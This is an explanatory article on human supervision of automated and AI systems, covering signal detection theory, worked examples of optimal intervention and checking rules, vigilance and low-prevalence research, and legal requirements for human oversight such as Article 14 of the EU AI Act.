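# Human oversight of AI compared with optimal rules: when people step in too late, too rarely or too often

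## When a supervisor should step in, and how the best rule is worked out

Human oversight of an automated system means that at least one person supervises it, usually with the authority to change what it does. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses roughly this definition, which includes stopping a system while it runs, reversing a faulty decision and adjusting settings to improve later results. Psychologists have studied people in this position since the 1940s, and laws on artificial intelligence (AI) now require such a person for some uses.

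Much of the research studies one decision that supervisors make repeatedly, whether to let the system proceed or step in. For many tasks, researchers can calculate how this decision should be made, given the evidence the supervisor had and how serious each kind of mistake is, and then compare that rule with what people did. People may step in too late, too rarely or too often. They may also do better than the rule, for example when they know something it leaves out.

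A driver following a satellite-navigation device faces this decision on a small scale. The device directs her into a side road, which may be open or may be closed for repairs that its map doesn't show. If the road is closed and she drives past it, she has caught a failure. If it is closed and she turns in, she has let a failure pass (a miss) and loses ten minutes getting back out. If it is open and she drives past it, she has intervened needlessly (a false alarm) and her journey takes a minute longer. If it is open and she turns in, nothing goes wrong.

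A driver using the navigation device is in the loop, because no turn happens until she makes it. If the car steers itself while she watches the road, she is on the loop. The car then acts unless she takes over, so a moment's inattention has the same effect as a decision to trust it. In either position, "intervention" means blocking, overriding or correcting the system, or taking over from it.

### The threshold rule

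Suppose that the driver, having seen whatever there is to see, puts the probability that the device is wrong at p. Let M be the cost of a miss and F the cost of a needless intervention. Each cost is a difference: M is how much worse off she is for following a bad instruction than for ignoring it, and F is how much worse off she is for ignoring a good instruction than for following it. Right decisions then cost nothing, and the expected costs of her two options are short expressions:

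- letting the system proceed costs p × M on average;
- stepping in costs (1 − p) × F on average.

She should step in when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F. Collecting the terms in p gives p × (F + M) > F, and so the rule is to step in when

p > F / (F + M).

Following the device when it is wrong would lose her ten minutes, and ignoring it when it is right would lose her one, so the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. She should ignore the device whenever she thinks the chance that it is wrong is higher than that. The threshold depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other. It is 50 per cent when the two are equally bad, and 1/101, just under 1 per cent, when a miss is a hundred times worse than a needless intervention. A supervisor of a dangerous machine who follows this rule will therefore often step in while believing that the machine is very probably right.

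The rule assumes that the intervention will succeed, though a late grab at a steering wheel may not. It also assumes that the supervisor already has the evidence in front of her, so it doesn't cover how often she should look, which itself takes time and attention.

### Signal detection theory

To apply the threshold rule, the supervisor needs a probability that she isn't given. She has to estimate it from roughly how often the system fails and what she can see of the particular case. Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on the limits of the senses, combines these two kinds of information.

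The theory places evidence of failure on a single scale. A failing system usually gives off more of this evidence than a working one, but the amounts vary from case to case and the two ranges overlap. The standard version, which *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* (Locke and Robinson, 2021) explains for clinical researchers, represents the ranges as two bell curves of the same width. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. When d′ is 0, the supervisor cannot tell failures from correct operation.

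The criterion is the point on the scale beyond which the supervisor steps in. Moving it changes how readily she acts but not how well she can tell the cases apart. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, stress that because the cases overlap, she will make mistakes wherever the criterion is set, and can reduce her misses only by accepting more false alarms.

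The criterion is easier to calculate with as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence when the system is failing divided by the probability of seeing it when the system is working. A supervisor with a criterion of β = 4 steps in only when the evidence is at least four times as likely under failure. A supervisor with the neutral criterion, β = 1, steps in as soon as the evidence points to failure.

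The best value of β follows from the threshold rule. From here on let p stand for the base rate, the share of cases in which the system is in fact failing. Before the supervisor looks, the odds of failure are p/(1 − p). By Bayes' theorem, the odds after she looks are the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of what she saw. In terms of odds, the threshold rule is to step in when the odds of failure exceed F/M. Putting these together, she should step in when the likelihood ratio exceeds

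β* = ((1 − p)/p) × (F/M).

The best criterion is higher when failures are rarer and lower when misses do more harm. *Atomoxetine modulates the relationship between perceptual abilities and response bias*, a study of monkeys' perceptual choices, credits the formula to Tanner and Swets and writes out all four payoffs. In this version, F is the value of correctly letting a case pass minus the value of a false alarm, and M is the value of a catch minus the value of a miss.

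### A worked example

Take a system that handles 1,000 cases and fails in 2 per cent of them, so that 20 cases are failures and 980 are not. A miss costs 100 units and a needless intervention costs 1. The supervisor's sensitivity is d′ = 2. The best criterion is

β* = (0.98/0.02) × (1/100) = 49 × 0.01 = 0.49.

Because β is 0.49, which is below 1, the supervisor should step in even on some evidence that is more typical of a working system than of a failing one. How often she will do so depends on where the criterion lies. On a scale where the curve for correct operation is centred at 0 and the failure curve at 2, the neutral point is midway, at 1. Locke and Robinson give the conversion ln β = c × d′, where c is the signed distance of the criterion from the midpoint. The natural logarithm of 0.49 is −0.713, and dividing by the d′ of 2 gives c = −0.357, so the criterion is at 1 − 0.357 = 0.643.

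A table of the normal distribution supplies the rest. Of the curve for correct operation, 26.0 per cent lies above 0.643, and 980 × 0.260 makes about 255 needless interventions at a cost of 255. Of the failure curve, 8.7 per cent lies below 0.643, and 20 × 0.087 makes about 1.75 misses at a cost of 175. The total is about 430. The same steps with other criteria give these results:

| Supervisor's rule | Criterion on the scale | Needless interventions | Misses | Total cost |
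|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never step in | – | 0 | 20 | 2,000 |
| β = 4, cautious about stepping in | 1.69 | 44.3 | 7.59 | 803 |
| β = 1, neutral | 1.00 | 155.5 | 3.17 | 473 |
| β = 0.49, the best criterion | 0.64 | 254.8 | 1.75 | 430 |
| β = 0.1, too ready to step in | −0.15 | 548.9 | 0.31 | 580 |
| Always step in | – | 980 | 0 | 980 |

The neutral supervisor's loss is only a tenth higher than the best supervisor's, so a modest error in the criterion does little harm. The cautious supervisor's loss is nearly double the best supervisor's. Always stepping in leads to less than half the loss of never stepping in, because the base rate of 2 per cent is above the threshold of 1/101. A supervisor who could see nothing about the cases should therefore stop every one.

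The example also shows why researchers measure sensitivity and criterion separately. A supervisor with half the sensitivity (d′ = 1) who places her criterion as well as possible has a total loss of about 798, almost the same as the cautious supervisor with d′ = 2. A manager could tell them apart only by their errors. The less sensitive supervisor makes about 573 needless interventions and 2.3 misses, while the cautious one makes 44 and 7.6. The first needs a clearer display or better training. The second sees well enough but needs a different instruction or incentive.

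A researcher can work backwards from a record of such errors to d′ and c. Locke and Robinson give the formulas d′ = z(H) − z(FA) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)], where H is the share of failures caught, FA is the share of correct cases in which the supervisor stepped in, and z converts a proportion into its position on the standard normal curve. The best supervisor in the example catches 91.3 per cent of failures and steps in on 26.0 per cent of correct cases. These rates have z-values of 1.357 and −0.643, which give d′ = 2 and c = −0.357.

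Once a supervisor's criterion is known, we can work out what beliefs would make it optimal. The cautious supervisor's β of 4 would be ideal if the system failed once in about 400 cases instead of once in 50, or if a miss cost about 12 units instead of 100. She may underestimate the risk, or her employer may complain about every stoppage while no one complains to her about misses. An experimenter can't distinguish these explanations from β alone, but can do so by changing one factor at a time.

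Locke and Robinson report that healthy observers in perceptual experiments commonly move their criterion in the right direction but stop too soon, somewhere between the neutral point and the best point, a pattern called conservatism. In one experiment they re-analysed, listeners had to tell a high tone from a low one and earned four times as much for correctly naming the high tone. The ideal criterion was −0.4. The control group averaged −0.13, about a third of the way from neutral to the ideal, and a group with anxiety or low mood averaged 0.05, slightly on the wrong side of neutral.

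If supervisors behave like those listeners, the direction of their error will depend on the task. A conservative supervisor steps in too rarely when β* is below 1, as in the worked example, and too often when failures are so rare that β* is well above 1. It is therefore unsafe to infer from one task that people generally trust machines too much or too little.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose this framework for AI supervision and extend it from inaccurate outputs to unfair ones. Someone must choose a standard of fairness before hits and misses can be counted for unfair outputs. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies the framework to the design of AI assistance. Two designs can produce the same accuracy even though one changes how much evidence people demand, and a study that reports only accuracy and agreement rates will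 not reveal that change.

### What a single miss can prove

Missing a failure does not necessarily mean the supervisor was careless, even though the evidence usually looks plain after an accident. In the worked example, the best possible supervisor still misses 1.75 failures in every 1,000 cases. In each of those cases, given the evidence she had, the chance of failure was below 1/101, so letting the system proceed was the right decision. More generally, Lynn and colleagues describe the best criterion as best on average, over a series of decisions.

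Managers should also tolerate unnecessary interventions. The best supervisor steps in about 273 times and is right 18 times, so about 93 per cent of her interventions are unnecessary. Even a case that looks exactly like the typical failure, at 2 on the scale, has only a 13 per cent chance of being one, because working cases outnumber failing ones by 49 to 1. A manager who concludes that she raises too many false alarms and presses her to step in less will increase the total cost.

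Evidence above the threshold at the moment of decision would count against a supervisor who did not step in. So would a run of cases in which her misses and false alarms imply a criterion far from the best one. If she missed the evidence because she was not looking, the fault lies in how often she looked, and the calculation above does not excuse it.

### Three different benchmarks

The claim that people supervise badly can mean several things, depending on what the researcher compares them with.

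One benchmark is the ideal observer, a calculated model of a supervisor who has exactly the evidence the human had and makes the best use of it. In the worked example, the ideal observer's loss is 430. Better decisions could remove any loss a person incurs above that amount, without any new information.

Another benchmark is the system left alone, which costs 2,000 units in the example. A company or legislator uses this benchmark when deciding whether to employ a supervisor at all. The cautious supervisor does well against it, saving about 1,200 units, but poorly against the ideal observer, whose cost is little more than half of hers. In other tasks, where the system seldom errs and people override it freely, they can do worse than the system would alone.

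The most demanding benchmark is the best combination of human and system. Suppose that the system reports a confidence score, that this score separates failures from correct cases with a d′ of 1.5, and that the system's mistakes are independent of the supervisor's. An automatic rule that applied the best criterion to the score alone would have a cost of about 604, as would a supervisor who simply obeyed the score. A supervisor who ignored the score and relied on her own d′ of 2 could do no better than 430. Because the two sources are independent, combining them gives a d′ of √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5, which lowers the cost to about 289. Even a supervisor who makes the best possible use of her own evidence could therefore cut her cost by about a third by also using the score.

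*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes between levels of effective oversight. At the least demanding level, people take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. At the next level, they detect its errors and decide whether to override them. The highest level is synergy, where the human and the AI together do better than either would alone, though human–AI teams often do worse than the better of the two.

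The best rule depends heavily on how the person and the system exchange information. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares giving people AI advice with collecting human and AI judgements independently and then combining them. People who receive advice do best with a neutral attitude towards it when they and the AI are about equally accurate, and with a more accepting one when the AI is more accurate. An accepting attitude can do harm when the person is the better judge. So neither "trust the system" nor "stay sceptical" is the right advice for every pairing.

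### The common errors and their names

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output, or on the absence of an alarm, despite available evidence to the contrary. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers two kinds of error. People make omission errors when they overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm, and commission errors when they follow a wrong recommendation.

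Complacency has more to do with checking than with deciding. A complacent supervisor checks an automated system less often than the best checking rule requires. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, many definitions also count this as complacency only if it leads to a failure in performance. That condition is awkward, because a supervisor who hardly checked but was lucky would not count as complacent. The two terms overlap in practice, and *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* treats both as causes of over-use, with lack of attention playing the central part.

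Under-reliance, the opposite fault, means giving a system's output less weight than its accuracy warrants. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect system is, possibly because they expected it to be perfect and so give too much weight to each error they see.

The vigilance decrement is the fall in detections of rare signals as a watch goes on. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that this fall does not by itself show that attention has failed. A watcher will miss more signals if their sensitivity drops or if they start to demand more evidence, but false alarms rise in the first case and fall in the second. In many classic tasks people raise almost no false alarms from the beginning, so researchers cannot use the data to tell the two explanations apart.

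### Laws that require a human supervisor

These distinctions matter in practice because lawmakers have made the human supervisor a main safeguard against faulty AI. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In the text that Sterz and colleagues quote, from shortly before final adoption in 2024, the provider must enable the supervisor to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override or disregard that output, and stop the system safely. The article also calls for supervisors to remain aware of automation bias, a possible tendency to over-rely on the system's output. The requirement does not yet apply. An amending law has moved the duties for high-risk systems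 to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026 in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force".

A warning in the manual is a weak remedy for bias, but according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) there is a considerable risk that providers will think the duty to raise awareness requires nothing more. The paper also describes a danger of overcorrection. Since oversight is meant to reduce risk, providers may have an incentive to build systems that nudge supervisors towards overriding too often. In the worked example, lowering the criterion from 1 to 0.49 saves money, but lowering it further to 0.1 costs more than keeping it at the neutral value of 1. A legal duty that pushes in only one direction, without regard to base rates or costs, can therefore overshoot the best rule.

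Green (2021) raises a more basic objection in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official texts from around the world. Some restrict wholly automated decisions, some require that officials be free to override the machine, and some call for "meaningful" oversight. He found little evidence to support any of these approaches. An agency can easily satisfy a ban on wholly automated decisions by having a person sign everything. Officials with discretion tend to use it badly, accepting wrong outputs and overriding right ones. Police in London, for example, judged the matches of a live facial-recognition system to be correct at three times the actual rate. None of the texts defined meaningful oversight, and the measures they proposed to support it, such as explanations of the algorithm's output, have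 often failed to help people spot errors and have sometimes made them trust wrong outputs more.

Green also concludes from this that if people cannot oversee an algorithm effectively, requiring them to do so is harmful, because it makes a flawed system look safe and shifts blame from the agency that bought it to the employee who uses it. His example is a 2016 judgment in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, at sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion to correct the tool and required a list of warnings to accompany its scores. Green objects that judges were told both that the scores were reliable and that they might be full of errors, with no way to tell which applied to a given defendant. He proposes that agencies justify in writing the use of an algorithm, with evidence that the planned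 oversight works, and obtain public approval before they adopt it.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, states that adding a human to the process does not by itself ensure better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, and that both critics and advocates have lacked an account of when oversight is effective. They propose four conditions. The supervisor must have causal power, meaning that she can change the outcome, which a stop button that does nothing would not let her do. She needs epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and how to avert it. She needs self-control, meaning that she can choose an action and carry it through, which she cannot do if the job is so dull that no normal person could stay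 attentive. She must also have fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk and has no conflicting interest, such as a hiring target.

With these conditions, we can replace a general doubt about human ability with questions about a particular job. Intervention options and training help meet some of the conditions, while time pressure and exhaustion make others harder to meet. Sterz and colleagues also cite designs that have worked. In one, the system produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. If the set contains only one answer, the system decides alone. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, people were more accurate when they had to choose from the set than when they could choose any answer.

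The reply is a persuasive answer to the view that oversight must fail, but weaker evidence that oversight succeeds where the law requires it. The conditions cover what a supervisor needs but not how much of it is enough, as Sterz and colleagues acknowledge. In the worked example's terms, a person can meet all four to a reasonable degree and still have a d′ of 1, or a criterion of 4. Ordinary office work can also quickly weaken these conditions. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 exam answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

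Whether a given supervisor can do a given job should then be measured. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, called for legislators to require randomised controlled trials for each high-risk application. The trials would test whether people use the system's advice when it is good and correct it when it is poor. If a trial shows that human oversight cannot prevent an application's biases, the article recommends against putting the system into use in its existing form.

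## Mackworth's clock: watching for rare signals

During the Second World War, British aircrews searched for German submarines by radar, and the operators missed some that appeared on their screens. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025), the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why. Shalev writes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that the practical question was how long an operator's shift should be.

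Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a simpler task, the Clock Test, and published the results in 1948. A six-inch pointer moved round a blank white face in equal steps, one every second. Occasionally it made a double jump, and the watcher had only to report these. Twelve double jumps came within 20 minutes, then none for ten minutes, and the cycle began again. A watcher saw about 1,800 movements each half-hour, and one in 150 was a signal. The task involved no automated system and no advice, so it shows how well people watch when trust in a machine isn't a factor.

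In a two-hour watch, Mackworth's participants missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 26 per cent in the second, 27 per cent in the third and 28 per cent in the fourth. The average watcher caught about ten of the 12 double jumps in the first half-hour and just under nine in each later one. Most of this fall, called the vigilance decrement, came between the first and second half-hours.

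Half-hour averages don't show exactly when detection falls. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, plotted the results of 37 studies and found that for stationary signals, such as a spot of light, detection fell only slightly and had essentially stopped falling after about 35 minutes. The drop was larger for moving signals like Mackworth's pointer, a difference Teichner attributed to tired eyes. If he was right, part of the decline Mackworth found came from following a pointer rather than from failing attention.

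### What restored detection

Some of Mackworth's participants worked for half an hour, rested for half an hour and then returned to the clock. Their performance recovered fully. Others did the two-hour watch while waiting for a telephone call, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Waiting for the call made them worse overall, but Shalev reports that they improved sharply once it came.

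The encouragement may not have been what helped. In another condition, Mackworth told participants to be on high alert and expect more signals after an hour, when an aircraft shown on a second display would supposedly enter a danger zone. This had no effect. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, therefore attribute the call's effect to the interruption and conclude that urging people to be attentive did nothing.

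Telling watchers how they were doing also reduced or removed the decrement. Later experimenters found that false feedback could work as well as true feedback, so part of the benefit probably comes from motivation. Supervisors of real systems rarely get any feedback, because nobody knows about a missed signal until it causes harm.

### Sensitivity, criterion or lapses

A watcher's false alarms can show whether she reports fewer signals because her sensitivity has dropped or because her criterion has become stricter. Suppose she catches 84 per cent of signals early on and raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of ordinary events. The formulas in the previous section give a sensitivity of d′ = 3.05. Later she catches only 72 per cent. If only her criterion has changed, her false alarms should fall to 0.7 per cent. If her sensitivity has dropped and her criterion is still the same distance from the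 midpoint, they should rise to 5 per cent, which gives a d′ of 2.23.

The first researchers to apply this method, in 1963, disagreed. Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion and no loss of sensitivity, although detections had not fallen in their experiment. Jane Mackworth and Taylor, who asked people to spot brief pauses in a moving clock hand, found a loss of sensitivity. By the late 1970s, Parasuraman had proposed a way to reconcile such results. He argued that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the watcher must compare each one with a standard held in memory, for example to notice that a tone is slightly louder than usual. The criterion becomes stricter in both slow and fast tasks.

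See and colleagues (1995) tested this account in a meta-analysis of 42 studies with 138 experimental conditions. They measured the fall in sensitivity between the first and last periods of each watch and divided it by a measure of the random variation in the scores. The average effect was 0.71, and sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions. Because it fell even in slow tasks and in tasks with no memory comparison, they concluded that a real loss of sensitivity was much more common than earlier reviewers had believed.

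Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) objected that many such losses could be an effect of the calculation. If people who raise almost no false alarms become stricter about what they count as a signal, their detections can fall but their false alarms hardly can, and the formulas then show a loss of sensitivity that has not happened. An example is the same fall in detections from 84 to 72 per cent, with no false alarms in either period. Because d′ cannot be calculated from a rate of zero, a researcher substitutes a small number, such as 0.1 per cent. The calculated d′ then falls from 4.08 to 3.67, even if the watcher can tell signals from other events as well as before.

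They supported the argument with an experiment in which people watched a stream of words for four-legged animals. For one group, all the other words named ordinary objects. For a second group, some of the other words named animals without four legs, which were easier to mistake for targets and caused more false alarms. When the researchers calculated sensitivity from all the words, both groups seemed to lose sensitivity. When they used only the targets and the confusable animals, that loss disappeared, but the stricter criterion remained.

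The experiment shows that the error can occur, but not that it explains the whole literature. Klein and Feltmate agree with critics that Thomson and colleagues passed over a large body of earlier work, and point out that the paper's title limits its claim to "modern" tasks, which are often short and easy.

McCarley and Yamani (2021) varied the strength of the signal and plotted how often people reported it at each strength, rather than relying on a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates. A stricter criterion means that people need a stronger signal before they report it, and poorer sensitivity makes the curve rise less steeply. If people stop attending altogether at times, they will sometimes miss even the strongest signals, and the curve will level off below 100 per cent. When McCarley and Yamani compared early with late performance, they found all three changes.

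The loss of sensitivity has been the least consistent of these findings. When other researchers applied the method to a large existing data set, they found evidence for lapses instead. Hemmerich and colleagues report that follow-up studies have confirmed only the stricter criterion and the lapses. The stricter criterion now has the best support and appears in almost every kind of task. A true loss of sensitivity probably occurs in some fast and demanding tasks, but its size is uncertain because many of the older estimates come from people who raised hardly any false alarms.

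### Explanations of the decline

According to the resource-depletion account, attention is a limited supply that continuous watching uses up. This fits the common experience that monitoring is tiring. But in their commentary *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) object that the account doesn't explain why performance drops so soon or why a short break restores it so quickly.

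Another group of theories attributes the decline to monotony. On the mindlessness account, people begin to respond automatically to a repetitive task and their minds wander. This explanation fits the Clock Test, but Sharpe and Tyndall consider it less plausible for complex and engaging tasks, where detection can also decline. On the resource-control account, a compromise, watchers still have the capacity to attend but gradually lose the control that keeps competing thoughts out. Either kind of mind-wandering would produce lapses, during which a person neither reports signals nor raises false alarms.

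People may come to demand more evidence because they learn how rare the signals are. This is a simpler explanation than depletion or mind-wandering, neither of which directly accounts for the change. Teichner observed that experimenters usually gave participants a short practice session in which signals were much more frequent than in the watch itself. Participants would then start the watch expecting too many signals and correct themselves as it went on. A reanalysis of 30 studies supports this idea, suggesting that people begin by reporting more signals than there are, then report fewer until the two numbers roughly match, which psychologists call probability matching.

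If so, part of the vigilance decrement is a sensible response to learning that signals are rarer than expected. Someone who practised with one signal in ten events and then finds one in 150 should become stricter about reporting them. But making only as many reports as there are signals is a poor rule when misses do a lot of harm. In the previous section's worked example, a supervisor who stepped in only 20 times, to match the 20 failures, would catch eight of them. The total cost would be about 1,209, against 430 for the best supervisor.

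### Rare targets in visual search

Even without a long watch, rarity makes people miss a larger share of signals. This is called the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures, a task that resembles checking X-rays of luggage. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did, and 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did.

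Some of these misses happen because people stop searching too soon. When targets were rare, people often gave up in less time than they would have needed, on average, to find one. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) cites several other studies in which people stopped early because targets were rare. But in further experiments, published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that a shift in criterion could explain the effect without any change in sensitivity.

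Whether that shift is a mistake depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If the two are equally bad, the best criterion, β*, rises from 1 to 9 to 99 as targets become rarer. To estimate what an ideal observer would do at each criterion, we assume that people in the half-and-half condition, who missed 7 per cent of targets, also raised false alarms on 7 per cent of the empty pictures. This gives d′ = 2.95.

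| Pictures with a target | Targets people missed | Best rule if both errors cost the same | Best rule if a miss costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 7% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 16% | 23% | 1% |
| 1% | 30% | 53% | 7% |

If a miss and a false alarm were equally bad, the people in the experiment were too willing to report a target. At the lowest prevalence, an ideal observer would have missed more than half of the targets, because almost every suspicious-looking picture would have been empty. If a miss were 100 times as bad as a false alarm, they would have missed over four times as many targets as they should. On these assumptions, their 30 per cent miss rate would have been right if a miss were about six times as bad as a false alarm.

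At an airport, a false alarm usually means that someone opens a bag, while a miss may let a bomb onto an aircraft. A screener who treats the two errors as even roughly comparable therefore searches too few bags. Her experience will encourage this, because every needless search delays the queue in front of her, and she may work for years without learning of a single miss.

### Inserted targets

One remedy is to make signals less rare. In experiments around 1960, researchers added artificial signals to a monitoring task and found that people then detected more of the real ones. The benefit was clearest when the artificial signals looked the same as real ones, but one study found a benefit even when people could tell them apart.

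Airports now apply the idea through threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener then learns that it was a test and whether she caught it. If one image in 50 contains an inserted threat, she sees a base rate of about 2 per cent, however rare real bombs are. She never feels the harm caused by a miss, and the employer in effect corrects for this by showing her more threats. The feedback also gives her practice at recognising them.

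Laboratory evidence suggests that the amount of exposure to targets matters. In their 2007 experiments, Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to make people less strict about rare targets, and most failed. A short burst of trials with common targets and full feedback did work. Afterwards, people stayed less strict for a while, even though targets were rare again and the feedback had stopped.

Wolfe and colleagues tried this method on 125 newly trained American airport screeners in 2013. The screeners first searched three blocks of simulated bags without feedback, and at most one bag in 20 contained a threat. In the fourth block, half the bags contained a threat and the screeners received feedback. The fifth block was like the first three. Screeners detected more threats in the fourth block than in the earlier ones, so professional training had not removed the low-prevalence effect. They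 also did better in the fifth block than in the first three, and were more willing to report a threat. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, since everyone did the blocks in the same order, and the study does not show how long the improvement would last at a checkpoint.

### Cueing for tired operators

Software can also point out where a target may be. Smith and colleagues tested this automatic target cueing on 36 military personnel trained to search sonar images of the sea floor for threats. Real operators may go through a whole set of images without finding a threat, often after a day on the water collecting the data. The participants stayed awake for more than 24 hours and did four sessions of a simulated search, one without cues while they were still alert and three with cues as they grew more tired. The software sometimes marked harmless objects and missed real targets,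 and its error rates stayed the same throughout.

Detection accuracy stayed stable across the three cued sessions. But the operators' confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right, and they trusted the cues less, although the software had not changed. Commanders use these confidence ratings to decide what to send to investigate or destroy an object.

The experiment can't show whether the cues protected detection from fatigue, because no one searched without cues while tired. Accuracy might have held up without them, because of practice or because the task was engaging enough.

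### From the laboratory to present monitoring jobs

Researchers have found similar declines at work. Sharpe and Tyndall cite studies in which trained lifeguards became markedly worse at detecting drowning swimmers within ten minutes, regardless of experience, and others in which security camera operators detected fewer threats over time. Their commentary argues that perfect vigilance is impossible, but these examples support the more modest conclusion that experience does not make people immune to these declines.

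The size of the decrement is much harder to generalize from the laboratory to real work. Participants in a typical experiment have had little practice, watch for one simple signal and face no consequences for missing it. But signals usually come far more often than in real work, and an operator who sees 24 an hour, as Mackworth's watchers did, has a better idea of what to look for than one who sees a single failure in a year. On the other hand, Teichner noted that complex tasks, with several kinds of target or a noisy background, tend to show less decline than simple ones, and many real displays are complex.

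Attempts to measure the decrement more precisely can make the task even less realistic. Researchers need false alarms to calculate sensitivity, so some have made signals fainter or asked for a confidence rating after every event. Harry Jerison, who studied vigilance from the 1950s, resisted this because he thought the rarity of false alarms helped make the Clock Test a good model of watchkeeping, and that an experimenter who induced them might be studying something else.

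The most useful difference to consider between Mackworth's task and a present-day job may be how long the evidence lasts. A double jump was over in a moment, and a watcher who had looked away could not see it again. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections do not decline when the signal stays in view. Someone watching live video or the road ahead of a self-driving car is in much the same position as Mackworth's participants, and regular breaks should help. A content moderator with a queue of posts, or a programmer approving a coding agent's commands, can take as long as they like over each case. Their attention may still fade during a session, but the low-prevalence experiments are a closer comparison, because participants in those also had the whole picture in front of them and stopped looking too soon.

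## The engine-monitoring task: how often to check a reliable machine

Mackworth's participants had nothing to do except watch the clock. Most supervisors have other work, and every look at the machine takes time away from it. An engineer with a boiler to look after and a report to write has to decide how often to read the gauge. If she checks every minute, she will never finish the report, but if she checks once a day, the boiler may overheat and stay that way for hours. Judging whether she checks too rarely requires knowing how often she should check, and researchers have worked on that calculation since the 1950s.

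### The best interval between checks

John Senders, a psychologist who studied how people divide their gaze among instruments, borrowed a result from communications engineering. If a signal contains no fluctuation faster than W cycles per second, an observer can reconstruct it completely from 2W evenly spaced readings per second. An observer can therefore check an instrument less often if it changes more slowly. They must read a needle every second if its fastest back-and-forth swing takes two seconds, but only every five seconds if that swing takes ten.

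In one of Senders's experiments, five people watched a bank of six dials. *Visual sampling processes revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) reports that how often they looked at a dial rose linearly with how fast it fluctuated. The paper adds that Senders did not record the pointers' positions in sync with the eye movements, so he could not tell whether people looked at a dial because of what its pointer was doing at the time.

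In *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, a 1966 report for NASA, Senders, Elkind and colleagues concluded that their results as a whole strongly supported the simple theory of how often and how long people look. They also proposed extending it so that the wait before the next look depends on the last reading. An observer can wait longer to recheck a gauge that was in the middle of its safe range than one that was near its limit.

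This theory describes how an observer can keep track of everything a needle does, but not whether doing so is worth the effort. In 1970, Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took that effort into account. He worked out how long a supervisor should wait between readings to get the highest payoff, assuming that after each reading she resets the controls as well as her information allows. She estimates in advance what a fresh reading is likely to be worth and compares that with the effort of taking it.

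A simple version for a machine that occasionally breaks down needs only three quantities. Let k be the cost of one check, λ the number of failures per hour, and D the damage done by each hour that a failure goes unnoticed. The supervisor checks every T hours. Her hourly cost has two parts:

- checks cost k/T, because she makes 1/T of them per hour;
- failures cost λ × D × T/2, because a failure is equally likely to begin at any point between two checks and so lasts half an interval on average before she finds it.

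A longer interval lowers the first cost and raises the second. The total is lowest where its rate of change is zero, which means that k/T² = λD/2. Solving for T gives the best interval:

T* = √(2k/(λD)).

If a check carries a penalty of 1 unit, the machine fails on average once in 100 hours (λ = 0.01) and an unnoticed failure does 200 units of damage an hour, then the optimal interval between checks is T* = √(2/2) = 1 hour. For a machine that fails a quarter as often, T* = √(2/0.5) = 2 hours. The interval doubles rather than quadruples because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the failure rate.

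| Time between checks | Hourly cost, machine that fails once in 100 hours | Hourly cost, machine that fails once in 400 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2.50 | 2.13 |
| 1 hour | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| 2 hours | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 hours | 4.25 | 1.25 |
| 8 hours | 8.13 | 2.13 |

A supervisor who waits twice or half as long as the optimal time between checks incurs a total loss only 25 per cent above the minimum. The best supervisor of the more reliable machine also takes longer to notice each failure, an hour on average instead of half an hour, so anyone who judged her only by how quickly she found failures would wrongly think she had become careless.

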